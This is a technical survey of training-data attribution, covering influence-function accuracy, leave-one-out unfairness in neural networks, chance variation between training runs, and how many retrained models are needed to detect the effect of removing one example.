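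The weight p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary because it is the slope of the logistic curve, the change in predicted probability per unit of score. If the score of a positive example on the boundary rises by 0.4, its residual falls from 0.5 to about 0.4. The same rise barely changes the residual of a safely classified example, which is already near zero, or of a badly misclassified one, which stays close to 1. Boundary examples therefore resist movement of the boundary the most, and the correction for removing one is larger than for the other two examples in the table. The correction can change whether a prediction is estimated to flip. With a test score of 0.105, the plain estimate for the boundary example leaves the test point just on the positive side, but the corrected estimate puts it on the negative side.

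We can check both estimates against an exact answer in a simple case. Suppose the training set consists of ten examples with identical features, five of them positive. Without a penalty on the parameters, logistic regression gives them all a score of 0. If we remove one positive example, four of the remaining nine are positive, and the exact new score is ln(4/5) ≈ −0.223. The plain estimate is −0.200 and the corrected one is −0.222. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, removing one positive shifts the score by about −0.02, because each example is more redundant.

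The correction works less well if only one of the ten examples is positive. This misfit has a predicted probability of 0.1, and the estimated change in score from removing it is −1 without the correction and −1.11 with it. But removing it leaves no positive examples, so the score actually falls without limit. The Newton step accounts for the curvature lost with the example, but not for how the remaining curvature changes as the scores move. A small shift hardly changes p(1 − p) near its peak at a probability of 0.5, but at 0.1 it falls as the score falls, and the loss keeps getting flatter. Both estimates can therefore badly understate the effect of removing a misfit that has little support from other examples.

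### How accurate the estimates are for linear classifiers

Without a penalty, the leverages of the n training examples add up to the number of parameters, d, so the average leverage is d/n. With ten parameters and 10,000 examples, the average correction is about 0.1%. The correction becomes important when there are nearly as many parameters as examples, or more.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on images, emails and sound recordings, using logistic regression. One data set had 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each. The plain estimates typically understated the changes in predictions and losses, while the corrected ones were close to the results of retraining. Most of these tests removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. In a test of single removals, they added one mislabelled image of a truck or a car to the training set, then estimated how removing it would change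 the model's score for that image. The corrected estimate was again much closer to the retrained result. A stronger penalty reduced the difference between the two estimates, because the penalty supplies curvature that remains when the example is removed.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) derives how quickly the errors shrink as the training set grows. It assumes logistic regression with d features drawn from a Gaussian distribution and a number of training examples, n, much larger than d². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average error in the parameters after one removal is d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the plain estimate. The same rates hold for the worst single removal. With 100 features, the plain estimate's error is about ten times as large as the Newton step's. The removal itself shifts the parameters by roughly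 √d/n, so with 100 features and a million examples, the error is about 0.01% of the shift for the plain estimate and 0.001% for the Newton step. Errors this small would matter only for test points whose new score is almost exactly zero.

### Early tests on digits, and the hinge loss

Koh and Liang found the close match on handwritten digits using a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They picked a misclassified test image and retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image.

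They also tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the training images. After 500,000 training steps it still hadn't reached a minimum, and its loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a constant to the curvature to make the formula usable. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. This was an easier test than retraining from scratch, because after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which probably kept the network near its original solution.

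The formula failed for a linear support vector machine. With labels of +1 and −1, this classifier's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf(x)), which is the allowance ξ from the soft-margin problem. The loss falls in a straight line to zero at yf(x) = 1 and stays at zero beyond that. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of this kink, so H contains only the curvature of the penalty. H therefore does not reflect how close the support vectors are to the kink, and the estimates greatly exaggerated the effects of removing them.

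The mislabelled example at −4 in the previous section shows how large the formula's error can be. Removing it raises the feature weight from 0.5 to 1. If we consider this weight alone, the curvature is 1 and the example's loss gradient is 4, so the formula predicts a new weight of 4.5. The formula doesn't account for the other examples, which limit the weight's movement as they reach their margins.

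Koh and Liang repaired the estimate by rounding off the kink. They kept the trained model but calculated influence with the smooth loss

t × ln(1 + e^((1 − yf(x))/t))

which approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks. With t = 0.001, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, and with t = 0.1 it was still 0.91. The curvature of this loss peaks at yf(x) = 1. The examples that do most to hold a support vector machine's boundary in place are therefore at the margin, whereas in logistic regression they are on the decision boundary itself.

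In another experiment, Koh and Liang changed a training image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, instead of removing the image. They trained only the last layer of the network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. For 335 of 591 test images, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction, with a different alteration for each test image. Altering ambiguous or mislabelled images was effective. One of these images contained both a dog and a fish, and the model was less sure of it than of any other training image. This fits the idea that examples with large residuals have more influence, although altering an image can move a prediction further than removing it would.

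### Where the sensitivity is concentrated

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* extends this analysis to many training algorithms, including those used for neural networks. The estimated shift in a removed example's own output is its prediction error times its prediction variance. For logistic regression, the error is the residual and the variance is uᵢ. Multiplying this product by p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve, gives the estimated change in the example's own predicted probability.

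That extra factor changes which examples seem most important. The three positive examples in the table have the same uᵢ, so the changes in their own probabilities are proportional to 0.0001, 0.125 and 0.081. The boundary example now ranks above the misfit. The change is largest at a predicted probability of one third, slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Removing a misfit may move its score further, but the logistic curve is flatter there, so the same shift in score changes the probability less.

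The paper compared estimated and actual changes in predicted probabilities on three data sets, using a different neural network for each. The estimates ranked the examples in roughly the same order as the actual changes. The ambiguous images mentioned earlier may be among the most sensitive examples partly because the paper measured changes in probabilities instead of scores. In a separate experiment on small images of clothing, the estimated sensitivity became concentrated in fewer images as training went on, probably because the network fitted most images increasingly well, leaving only a few with large residuals.

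### Replacing the network with a Gaussian process

In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the distributions of a learning algorithm's predictions with and without an example in the training set, across all the models that training randomness could produce. They estimate it without retraining or assuming that the network has reached a minimum.

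To calculate it, they replace the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel K specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. Very wide neural networks with random starting parameters behave like a Gaussian process with a known kernel. For a training set D with labels y and noise variance σ², the mean prediction at an input q is

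K(q, D) (K(D, D) + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Calculating this with and without an example gives the effect of removing it, without any training. The effect depends on how badly the model without the example predicts it, and on how strongly the outputs at q and at the example vary together. These two factors are much like the residual and similarity in logistic regression.

Ye and colleagues trained real networks with and without randomly chosen examples and compared their estimates with the actual change in prediction at the removed example. Their estimates correlated better with the actual changes than those from influence functions or TracIn, which adds up the similarity between training and test gradients over the course of training. The calculation took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, while training the networks took 100 hours.

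They also searched for the input whose prediction changes most when an example is removed. For image data, this was the removed example itself in the Gaussian process and a slightly altered version of it in trained networks. This supports the idea that predictions change most for test points similar to the removed example. Whether a test point's predicted class flips also depends on its distance from the decision boundary, which this measure does not include.

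### Accuracy in large networks

For large neural networks, the assumptions behind the formula usually fail. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that training rarely reaches a true minimum and that the Hessian often has flat or negatively curved directions. Adding curvature to fix this means the formula no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining. The effect of a removal can also vary with the random seed, which even a perfect calculation would not change.

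Older tests gave mixed results. According to *IMU* (2025), a 2021 study by Basu and colleagues found that the estimates often failed to predict the results of retraining, and that their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width, architecture and regularisation.

Unrolled differentiation does not require the model to have reached a minimum, because it differentiates through the whole course of training instead of relying on the curvature at the end (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) made this calculation exact for large models. They fix the seed and the data order, so that the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. Their method then works backwards through training, calculates how a small change in an example's weight at each step would have affected the final test loss,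 and adds up the results.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of training examples and retraining with the same seed. With 1% of the data removed, the average correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters. The best older methods reached about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. The predicted losses also had the right scale, which matters for flips because we can't tell from a correct ranking alone whether a shift is large enough to cross the boundary.

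Removing 1% of the images in this test meant removing about 500. The straight-line approximation became less accurate as more images were removed, so it should work even better for one image. But one image also has a much smaller effect, which small irregularities in training could obscure. The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition without modification.

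Another limitation is that each test point takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops the approach for many test points at once. The exact calculation can also fail on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) trained language models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch, and when the calculation covered thousands of steps, it produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Stabilising the calculation gave finite scores, but only retraining could show whether they predicted the effect of removing data.

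Approximations that need less computation now work at much larger scales. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, computed influence scores for a model with 70 billion parameters over 3.8 million training examples. Checking such scores by retraining is much harder at that size. They compared predictions based on the scores with the outputs of retrained models for a far smaller language model, GPT2-small. Those models were retrained on subsets of the data, so the comparison tests the removal of groups instead of single examples.

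High influence scores often identify relevant training data, but this is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate than correctly predicting the effect of a removal. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of language models, one with and one without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact.

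For smooth linear classifiers with many more examples than parameters, we can usually trust the estimated shift from a single removal, unless the removed example is an isolated misfit. For large networks, the best evidence comes from experiments that removed hundreds of examples with the random seed fixed and measured losses rather than predicted classes. Predicting whether a class flips is harder, because the error in the estimate has to be smaller than the distance between the test point's new score and zero. That distance is often smallest for test points near the boundary, where flips are most likely.

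## How many predictions change when a neural network loses one example

The most direct way to count how many predicted classes change is to retrain the network without an example. Black and Fredrikson (2021) did this on five data sets in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*. They were concerned about fairness, and argue that approving a woman's car loan only because an unrelated customer happened to be in the training data is arbitrary, even if the bank's model is accurate overall.

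### Leave-one-out unfairness

Black and Fredrikson define a person's leave-one-out unfairness as the largest change in the probability of any predicted class that removing one training example can cause:

LUF(x) = max |P(k) − P₋ᵢ(k)|, over all training examples i and all classes k

P(k) is the probability that a model trained on the full data puts person x in class k, and P₋ᵢ(k) is the same probability when example i is removed from the training data. Both probabilities are over training randomness, the variation between models trained on the same data. Suppose 90% of models trained on the full data approve a loan applicant, compared with 60% of those trained without customer A and 85% of those trained without customer B. If no other removal changes the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points, the applicant's leave-one-out unfairness is 0.3.

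If training is deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1. A person then scores 1 if removing some single training example flips their prediction, and 0 otherwise. The average score, called the expected leave-one-out unfairness, is the share of people with at least one such flip.

The experiments use this deterministic version because estimating the probabilities would take many training runs for every removal. Its values can differ from those given by the probabilistic definition. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of being approved by a trained model, whichever customers are in the data. Under the probabilistic definition, her leave-one-out unfairness is zero, since no removal changes that chance. But with one fixed random seed, any removal that disturbs training enough may change her result, and her deterministic value is then 1.

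Leave-one-out unfairness covers everyone's predictions, unlike leave-one-out error, which tests the model only on the removed example. Black and Fredrikson show how much this difference can matter with an artificial learning rule for three points. Removing any point leaves the error on that point unchanged, so a stability measure based on those errors is zero. But each point's prediction flips when some other point is removed, so all three have a leave-one-out unfairness of 1.

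The measure also does not count movements of the boundary where there are no people. For example, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier might be trained on two classes that each fill a disc of diameter d, with the centres 3d apart and at least two training examples in each disc. Removing one example can shift the boundary in the empty space between the discs, but nobody's prediction flips, because everyone is still within d of an example of their own class and at least 2d from any example of the other.

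### The experiments

For each data set, Black and Fredrikson trained a network on the full training set. They then trained 100 more, each with a different randomly chosen example removed, or 50 for the face data because of the computation required. All runs used the same random seed and starting parameters, and they switched off the small variations that graphics processors normally introduce. The networks were small by current standards. The Adult network had a single hidden layer of 200 units, and the face network had four convolutional layers. Black and Fredrikson also trained linear models in the same way for comparison.

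| Data set | What the model predicts | Training examples | Network accuracy | Linear accuracy | Share with at least one flip (network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Whether a person is creditworthy | 800 | 75.0% | 74.5% | about 7% |
| Adult (US census) | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | about 15,000 | 84.2% | 84.0% | about 10% |
| Seizure | Whether a brain recording shows a seizure | 7,950 | 97.4% | 81.1% | 3–4% |
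| Fashion-MNIST | Type of clothing in an image, out of ten | 60,000 | 91.1% | 83.7% | 6–8% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Whether two photographs show the same person | 6,873 pairs | 87.0% | 57.9% | about 77% |

With fixed seeds, the shares in the last column are lower limits. A sample of 100 removals out of 15,000 leaves out most of the removals that could flip someone's prediction, and testing more could only raise the shares.

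The share of predictions that flipped didn't follow the usual signs of a good model. The German Credit network was 25 percentage points less accurate on new data than on its training data, a sign of heavy overfitting. The Adult network's gap was only about 3 points, but more of its predictions flipped. Fashion-MNIST has 75 times as many training examples as German Credit and a similar share of flips. But Black and Fredrikson compared five different tasks and didn't vary the amount of data within any of them, so it's still quite possible that more data would reduce flips on any given task.

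Flips also appeared every time the experiment was repeated with other random seeds and network designs. A deeper network raised the share for Adult by nearly 10 percentage points, and removing dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, had a similar effect on Fashion-MNIST. Network size had no consistent effect, as the same shallower design had fewer flips on German Credit but more on Seizure.

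The face result needs more caution than the others. To save memory, the program drew new random pairs of photographs during training, so the compared runs differed in more than the missing image. An appendix to *Leave-one-out Unfairness* describes a rerun with a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals. About 69% of predictions still flipped at least once, so the random pairs can't explain most of the effect. But the network in the rerun was trained on far fewer distinct pairs, and its accuracy was only 76%.

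### What a single removal changes

The shares in the table combine many removals, and a single removal changes far fewer predictions. In the face data, 77% of predictions flipped under at least one of 50 removals, while the reported effect of removing a single image was 12%. In the Adult data, one removal changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set, compared with 10% over 100 removals. On all five data sets, every removal in the sample changed at least one other prediction.

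Test accuracy can barely change even when many predictions flip. In the face example, it changed by less than 2 percentage points. With two classes, each flip either creates an error or corrects one, so if 12% of predictions flipped, between 5% and 7% of all predictions became wrong and the other flips corrected errors. A company that checked only the retrained model's accuracy would miss most of this change.

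The removals must have repeatedly flipped predictions for the same people. If each of the 100 Adult removals had flipped a random 2% of predictions, independently of the others, about 87% of people would have had at least one flip. The actual figure was about 10%. The removal that changed 603 predictions may have been unusually disruptive, but even at 0.5% per removal, the expected figure would be 39%. If 2% was typical, the average affected person got a different prediction in about 20 of the 100 retrained models.

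This makes it hard to say that an affected person's prediction depends on one particular stranger's data. It seems more likely that some predictions are so fragile that many different small changes to training can flip them, which would fit Black and Fredrikson's finding that changing only the random seed has an effect of similar size.

### Confident predictions in linear models and networks

The linear models' results largely matched the predictions in the first section's table. They had substantially fewer flips than the networks on every data set except the faces, where the linear model was only slightly better than guessing. On every data set except Fashion-MNIST, all their flips were in predictions within 10 percentage points of 50%. That range corresponds to a logistic score between about −0.4 and 0.4, so only test points near the boundary changed class.

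On German Credit and Adult, the linear models were within about half a percentage point of the networks' accuracy, so choosing a network meant less stable predictions for almost no gain in accuracy. On Seizure and Fashion-MNIST, the networks were much more accurate, so the choice is less obvious.

The networks also flipped confident predictions. On most of the data sets, a substantial part of the flipped predictions had a confidence above 0.9 in the original model. The exception was Adult, where flips became much rarer as confidence rose.

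The clearest individual case comes from the Adult dataset. The original network predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. Black and Fredrikson removed a 39-year-old man from the training data who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry, and the retrained network made the opposite prediction about the woman. The two people have no obvious connection. Removing him changed 603 predictions, including hers.

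A case from the face data is more extreme. The original network judged photographs of two clearly different people to be a match, with a confidence of 0.84. After the removal of a third person's image, its estimated probability of a match was 0.07. In terms of scores, this is a fall from about 1.7 to −2.6, or a shift of −4.2. The linear models' flips outside Fashion-MNIST needed shifts of only about 0.4 at most. (The removal corrected an error here, but a correct prediction that depends on the absence of one stranger's photograph is no less arbitrary.)

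Black and Fredrikson attribute the difference to the shape of the boundary. A linear boundary has to move as a whole, and removing one example among thousands doesn't move it far. A network's boundary can be arbitrarily complicated and overly sensitive to individual examples. The flip condition, |Δ| ≥ |f(x)|, applies to both kinds of model, but Δ can be very large for a network, so a large score from one trained network is weak evidence that the prediction would stay the same after retraining.

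### Flips far from the removed example

To illustrate how removing one example might affect unrelated predictions, Black and Fredrikson plotted a network's decision boundary in two dimensions. They placed 100 points at random, gave each a random label, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Then they removed one point and retrained. The boundary stayed roughly where it was near the missing point but moved noticeably elsewhere. The network also became more confident across a region on the right of the plot, and its prediction for one of the points there flipped.

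This setting is harsh because the labels follow no pattern, so the network can only memorise them, and it has about two million parameters for 100 labels. Many very different boundaries would fit those points equally well, so a slightly different training run can easily move the boundary where the data don't determine it. The picture shows that distant changes are possible, but not how common they are with real data. In the real data sets, the evidence for distant effects is mostly that the people involved look unrelated in their photographs or census records, but the network may represent them as more similar than they appear to us.

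Other research suggests that the effect of a removal is mostly local. As described in the previous section, Ye and colleagues found that predictions change most at or very near the removed example. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (Deng, He and Su, 2020) estimated how removing each training image in CIFAR-10 would change the loss on each test image. Removing an image of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as on cats. In a linear model, the effect depended much less on whether the two images belonged to the same class.

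For the network, the largest estimated change in loss for any pair of training and test images was 3.05, but no training image had an effect above about 0.02 when averaged over all test images. Removing a training image that greatly affects the loss on one test image therefore usually has very little effect on the rest.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the distant flips, because both methods leave out the irregular part of a single training run. Ye and colleagues studied the distribution of predictions over many possible runs. Deng and colleagues used influence functions on a network whose earlier layers were already trained and fixed, so those layers could not change. Removing an example might have a systematic effect on similar inputs and an unpredictable effect elsewhere. Comparing two runs with the same seed would detect both effects.

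The same seed doesn't guarantee that the two runs stay close, either. Training programs usually shuffle the examples and process them in small batches. Removing one example can completely change the shuffled order, and even without shuffling, it shifts every later batch by one example. When Li and colleagues tested their influence scores on single removals, they avoided this by deleting the text from its batch, leaving seven texts instead of eight, and keeping all the other batches the same. Black and Fredrikson don't list this precaution among their controls, so some of their distant flips could come from the reordering rather than the missing example.

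### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

A network that resists small changes to its inputs might also resist small changes to its training data. Black and Fredrikson tested two methods of making networks resist small input changes, using every data set except the one of faces.

Adversarial training alters each training example, within a set distance, so that the network performs badly on it, then trains the network on the altered version. Black and Fredrikson tried two forms, PGD and TRADES. Both made the networks less stable, roughly doubling the share of people with at least one flip on most data sets and nearly tripling it on German Credit. On Adult, PGD raised the share from about 10% to about 25%, even though the network was just as accurate on new data as on its training data. On Seizure, TRADES increased the flips but PGD did not.

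Their tentative explanation is that adversarial training penalises the network for changing its prediction anywhere within the chosen distance of a training example. Each example then constrains predictions over a larger region, so removing it can let them change throughout that region. This is plausible, but the comparison has flaws. According to the appendix, the German Credit networks used batches of 4 examples under adversarial training and 32 under ordinary training, and the Adult networks used batches of 32 and 128. Smaller batches make each update noisier, which alone could make training less stable. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD also reduced accuracy from 91% to 79%, so the comparison there is with a considerably worse model. TRADES kept accuracy at 90%, so lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

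Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the trained network's predictions for them, without changing the network. These experiments used between 1,000 and 10,000 noisy copies. On most data sets, smoothing changed the share of affected people by less than one percentage point. That makes sense if removals move large stretches of the boundary. Averaging over a small neighbourhood can smooth out small irregularities in the boundary, but if the boundary has moved past the entire neighbourhood, nearly all the noisy copies change class.

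Training a neural network to be robust to altered inputs can make it less robust to missing training data.

### Removing examples near the boundary

Black and Fredrikson chose the removed examples at random and don't report how far they were from the boundary. We can learn a lot from their results about which test points flip, but not whether removing a boundary example flips more of them than removing any other. The results are evidence against one expectation in the first section's table, that removing a correctly classified example far from the boundary usually flips nothing. Every sampled removal flipped at least one prediction, and with networks this accurate, it is unlikely that all the sampled examples were near the boundary or misclassified.

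The obvious next experiment is to group the training examples by margin, remove some from each group, and retrain the network each time, but a search of papers from mid-2024 onwards found none that did this. Recent studies with single removals chose their examples in other ways and didn't measure how many predictions changed. Li and colleagues removed 50 randomly chosen texts, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024 and retrained GPT2-small with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They did this to check influence scores for a language model, which has no single boundary between two classes.

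*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports 200 experiments, each removing one crystal from a training set of 35,476. The researchers trained a new network from scratch each time, with one fixed seed, and measured its error on the removed crystal. The error tended to be larger when neighbouring crystals had a different value of the predicted property, and this mattered more than how far away the neighbours were. The network predicts a number, so there are no classes to flip. For a classifier, the analogous case would be an example whose neighbours have a different label, which is common near a decision boundary. Similar examples may therefore do little to make up for a removed one if their labels disagree.

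*The Memory Perturbation Equation* reports an older experiment that removed random examples one at a time: 1,000 each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 100 from CIFAR-10. Like Koh and Liang, the researchers continued training from the full model's parameters instead of retraining from scratch. They measured the change only in the prediction for the removed example, so their results can't show whether any other prediction flipped.

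The closest work on margin comes from machine unlearning, which tries to erase an example's influence from a trained model without retraining it. In *Instance-Level Difficulty*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) asked why some examples are harder to unlearn than others. They applied four unlearning methods to single training images in an 18-layer network, using handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They estimated each image's margin, or distance from the decision boundary, both by finding the smallest change to the image that would alter its predicted class and by treating the network's last layer as a linear classifier and measuring the distance there.

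Neither distance had a clear relationship with how difficult the image was to unlearn. The number of similar images in the training set didn't either, which is surprising if redundancy keeps predictions from changing. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are approximations but conclude that distance from the boundary isn't a reliable guide for single removals.

The result is only indirect evidence about retraining. Rizwan and colleagues counted an unlearning as successful if the model's confidence on the removed image changed a great deal while its other predictions stayed about the same. Retraining doesn't have to meet that criterion. If a network is retrained without one ordinary picture of a cat, it will probably still recognise that picture from what it learned from all the other cats, and the correct outcome is almost no change. An unlearning method judged on making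 the network forget the picture has to counteract what it learned from the other cats. An image could therefore be very hard to unlearn because leaving it out of training would have made no difference.

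## Telling the effect of a removal from chance variation in training

Two neural networks trained on exactly the same data make different predictions for some inputs. If a prediction flips after an example is removed, the removal may therefore have had little effect on it. Comparing one network trained with the example to one trained without it can't separate the example's influence from chance.

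### Why networks trained on the same data disagree

Training usually starts from random parameters, shuffles the examples, and often alters images at random, for instance by flipping them. Graphics processors also add tiny numerical differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one of these sources of variation at a time, training 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each. Whichever source they varied, two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images on average. Yet the networks were almost equally accurate, at around 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

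They then fixed every source of randomness and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both eventually reached about 90%, but networks that differed only in this way still disagreed on 10.6% of the images.

Removing a training example almost always disturbs the parameters more than that, so it should cause at least as much divergence. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes reliably make two otherwise identical training runs diverge if they come early, but much less so later. Every example normally appears in the first pass through the data, so removing one disturbs training early, when small changes have the most effect. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied a lot between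 tasks.

When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model's starting weights, no test prediction changed, because training a linear model always leads to the same minimum. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable. So if removing an example flips a prediction in a fully trained linear classifier, we can attribute the flip to the missing example.

Chance could plausibly account for most of the flips that Yadav and Chaudhuri saw after removing nearest neighbours (0.8% for MNIST and 21.2% for CIFAR-10). With no removals, the predictions of Summers and Dinneen's networks differed on 0.56% of MNIST images and on between 4.8% and 20.1% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the architecture.

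*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found disagreements between runs among both correctly classified and misclassified images, though they were more common among the misclassified ones. Runs can disagree without one of them having gone badly. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), runs with noticeably different accuracy on a test set would perform almost equally well on the population that the test set came from.

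### One seed or the average over seeds

Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish two questions about a removal. The first is whether one particular model would have predicted something else if it had been trained with the same seed but without the example. A rejected loan applicant might ask this about the model that rejected her. The second is whether models trained without the example tend to predict something else when we average over seeds. A developer deciding whether to delete the example before training the next model needs the answer to the second question.

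*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls the average the expected leave-one-out effect. We can estimate it by retraining many times with and without the example, but the paper warns that noise from retraining often obscures the effect of a single removal. Much confusion comes from mixing up the two questions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) says a major lesson of recent work is that researchers should choose the quantity they want before choosing how to approximate it.

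As the loan example in the previous section showed, a removal can flip an applicant's prediction under one seed without changing her chance of approval across seeds. If that chance is p and the original and retrained models' predictions for her are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, 32% when p is 0.8, and about 2% when p is 0.99.

Chance variation in training would explain a pattern in Black and Fredrikson's census data, where the average affected person may have received a different prediction from about 20 of 100 retrained models. If 80% of models put a person in the same class as the original model does, about 20 of 100 would differ even if no removal had any effect on average.

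Black and Fredrikson also trained the same network on the full data with 100 different seeds and counted changed predictions in the same way as for the 100 removals. The new seeds flipped more predictions than the removals on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit, but fewer on Adult and Seizure. The additional flips from removals on Adult and Seizure might reflect real effects of the removed examples, but they would have needed many seeds for each removal to establish that.

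Comparing average predictions across runs can miss a change in their spread, which also affects how often a test point's predicted class flips. In a small regression task, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* identified a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. The same could happen in a classifier. Suppose a test point's score is normally distributed over runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2% of models then give it a negative score, which puts it in the other class. If a removal doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean, about 16% do.

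### How consistent leave-one-out scores are

If the effect of removing an example were a stable property of the data, it should be similar across training seeds. Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested this in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* with small convolutional networks. One task was telling handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST training images. The other was telling As from Bs, using about 800 images from CoMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. The networks' accuracy was between 95% and 100%.

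In one experiment, researchers removed each training image in turn, retrained from the same starting parameters, and recorded the change in loss on each of 200 test images. They then repeated this with different starting parameters and correlated the two sets of loss changes. The average correlation was 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. Of the training images in the most influential tenth under one initialisation, 18.8% of the digits and 11.6% of the letters were also in the top tenth under another, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Changing the order of the data or the batch size gave only slightly higher correlations, at most 0.147.

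Researchers often treat leave-one-out retraining as the ground truth for judging influence estimates. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that this makes sense only for convex problems, where training has a definite optimum. In a deep network, removing an example changes every state of the model after the point where training would first have used it. All later examples then update a different model, so the final difference in loss includes changes in their effects as well as the absence of the removed example's own effect. If the retraining result depends on the random seed, a method whose estimates differ from it isn't necessarily wrong.

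Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend dealing with this variation by averaging over runs. They compared averages from two separate sets of 20 models, each with its own initialisation and data order. For the digits, the correlation rose from 0.238 for single models to 0.595 for the averages. For the letters, it rose only from 0.004 to 0.007. The expected effect is well defined in both cases, but 20 models were far too few to measure it for the letters. If the single-model correlation of 0.004 is accurate, two averages would each need about 250 models to correlate at 0.5, and the result with 20 models suggests that they would need even more.

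Other methods were much more consistent. Grad-Cos, which measures the angle between the loss gradients of a training and a test example, had correlations above 0.95 across initialisations. This isn't evidence that it is accurate, because a formula can give stable scores by leaving out whatever makes the effect of a removal vary.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked which individual effects stand out from the noise. They used tiny training sets, with 150 MNIST images from three classes and 500 CIFAR-10 images, so that they could examine every pair of a training and a test image. For each removal they trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, and took five snapshots from the end of each run. A t-test then gave a p-value for each pair. If removals had no effect at all, a well-calibrated test would give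 an average p-value of about 0.5. The actual averages were 0.331 for MNIST and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. (The exact values shouldn't carry too much weight, since snapshots from the same run aren't independent.)

When they fixed the starting parameters and varied only the batches, the average for MNIST fell to 0.025, so many removals had a consistent effect for a given starting point. They conclude that initialisation is the larger source of noise, whereas Summers and Dinneen found all sources about equally disruptive. Training on only 150 images gives small differences in the batches much less chance to grow, which may explain the disagreement.

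Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with little noise in most of their experiments, although such pairs were rare. They recommend trusting influence scores only for these pairs, but finding them requires repeated retraining.

### How many models we need

Suppose that half of the models trained on the full data put a test point in the positive class, and that removing one example raises this share to 52%. To detect a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ with a standard two-sided test, the number of models needed in each condition is about

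n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With shares of 50% and 52%, n is about 9,800. To study the effect of one removal on one test point, we would need about 9,800 models trained with the example and another 9,800 trained without it.

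| Share of positive predictions with the example | Share without it | Models needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 1% | 3% | 765 |

The last row shows that a rise of two percentage points is easier to detect when nearly all models agree to begin with. Test points near the boundary are the most likely to flip, and it is also hardest to show that a removal caused those flips.

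Recording scores instead of classes somewhat reduces the number of models needed. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of models predicting a class corresponds to a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which takes about 6,300 models per condition to detect. Using the same seeds in both conditions could reduce the number much more, but only if runs with the same seed stay similar after the removal. The one-bit experiment suggests that they usually diverge when networks are trained from scratch. Pairing seeds should work better when fine-tuning a pre-trained network.

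If we search for influential examples by testing each of 50,000 training examples at the 5% level, and none has any effect, about 2,500 will appear significant. Dividing the significance level by 50,000 guards against this, but raises the requirement in the first row to about 41,000 models per condition.

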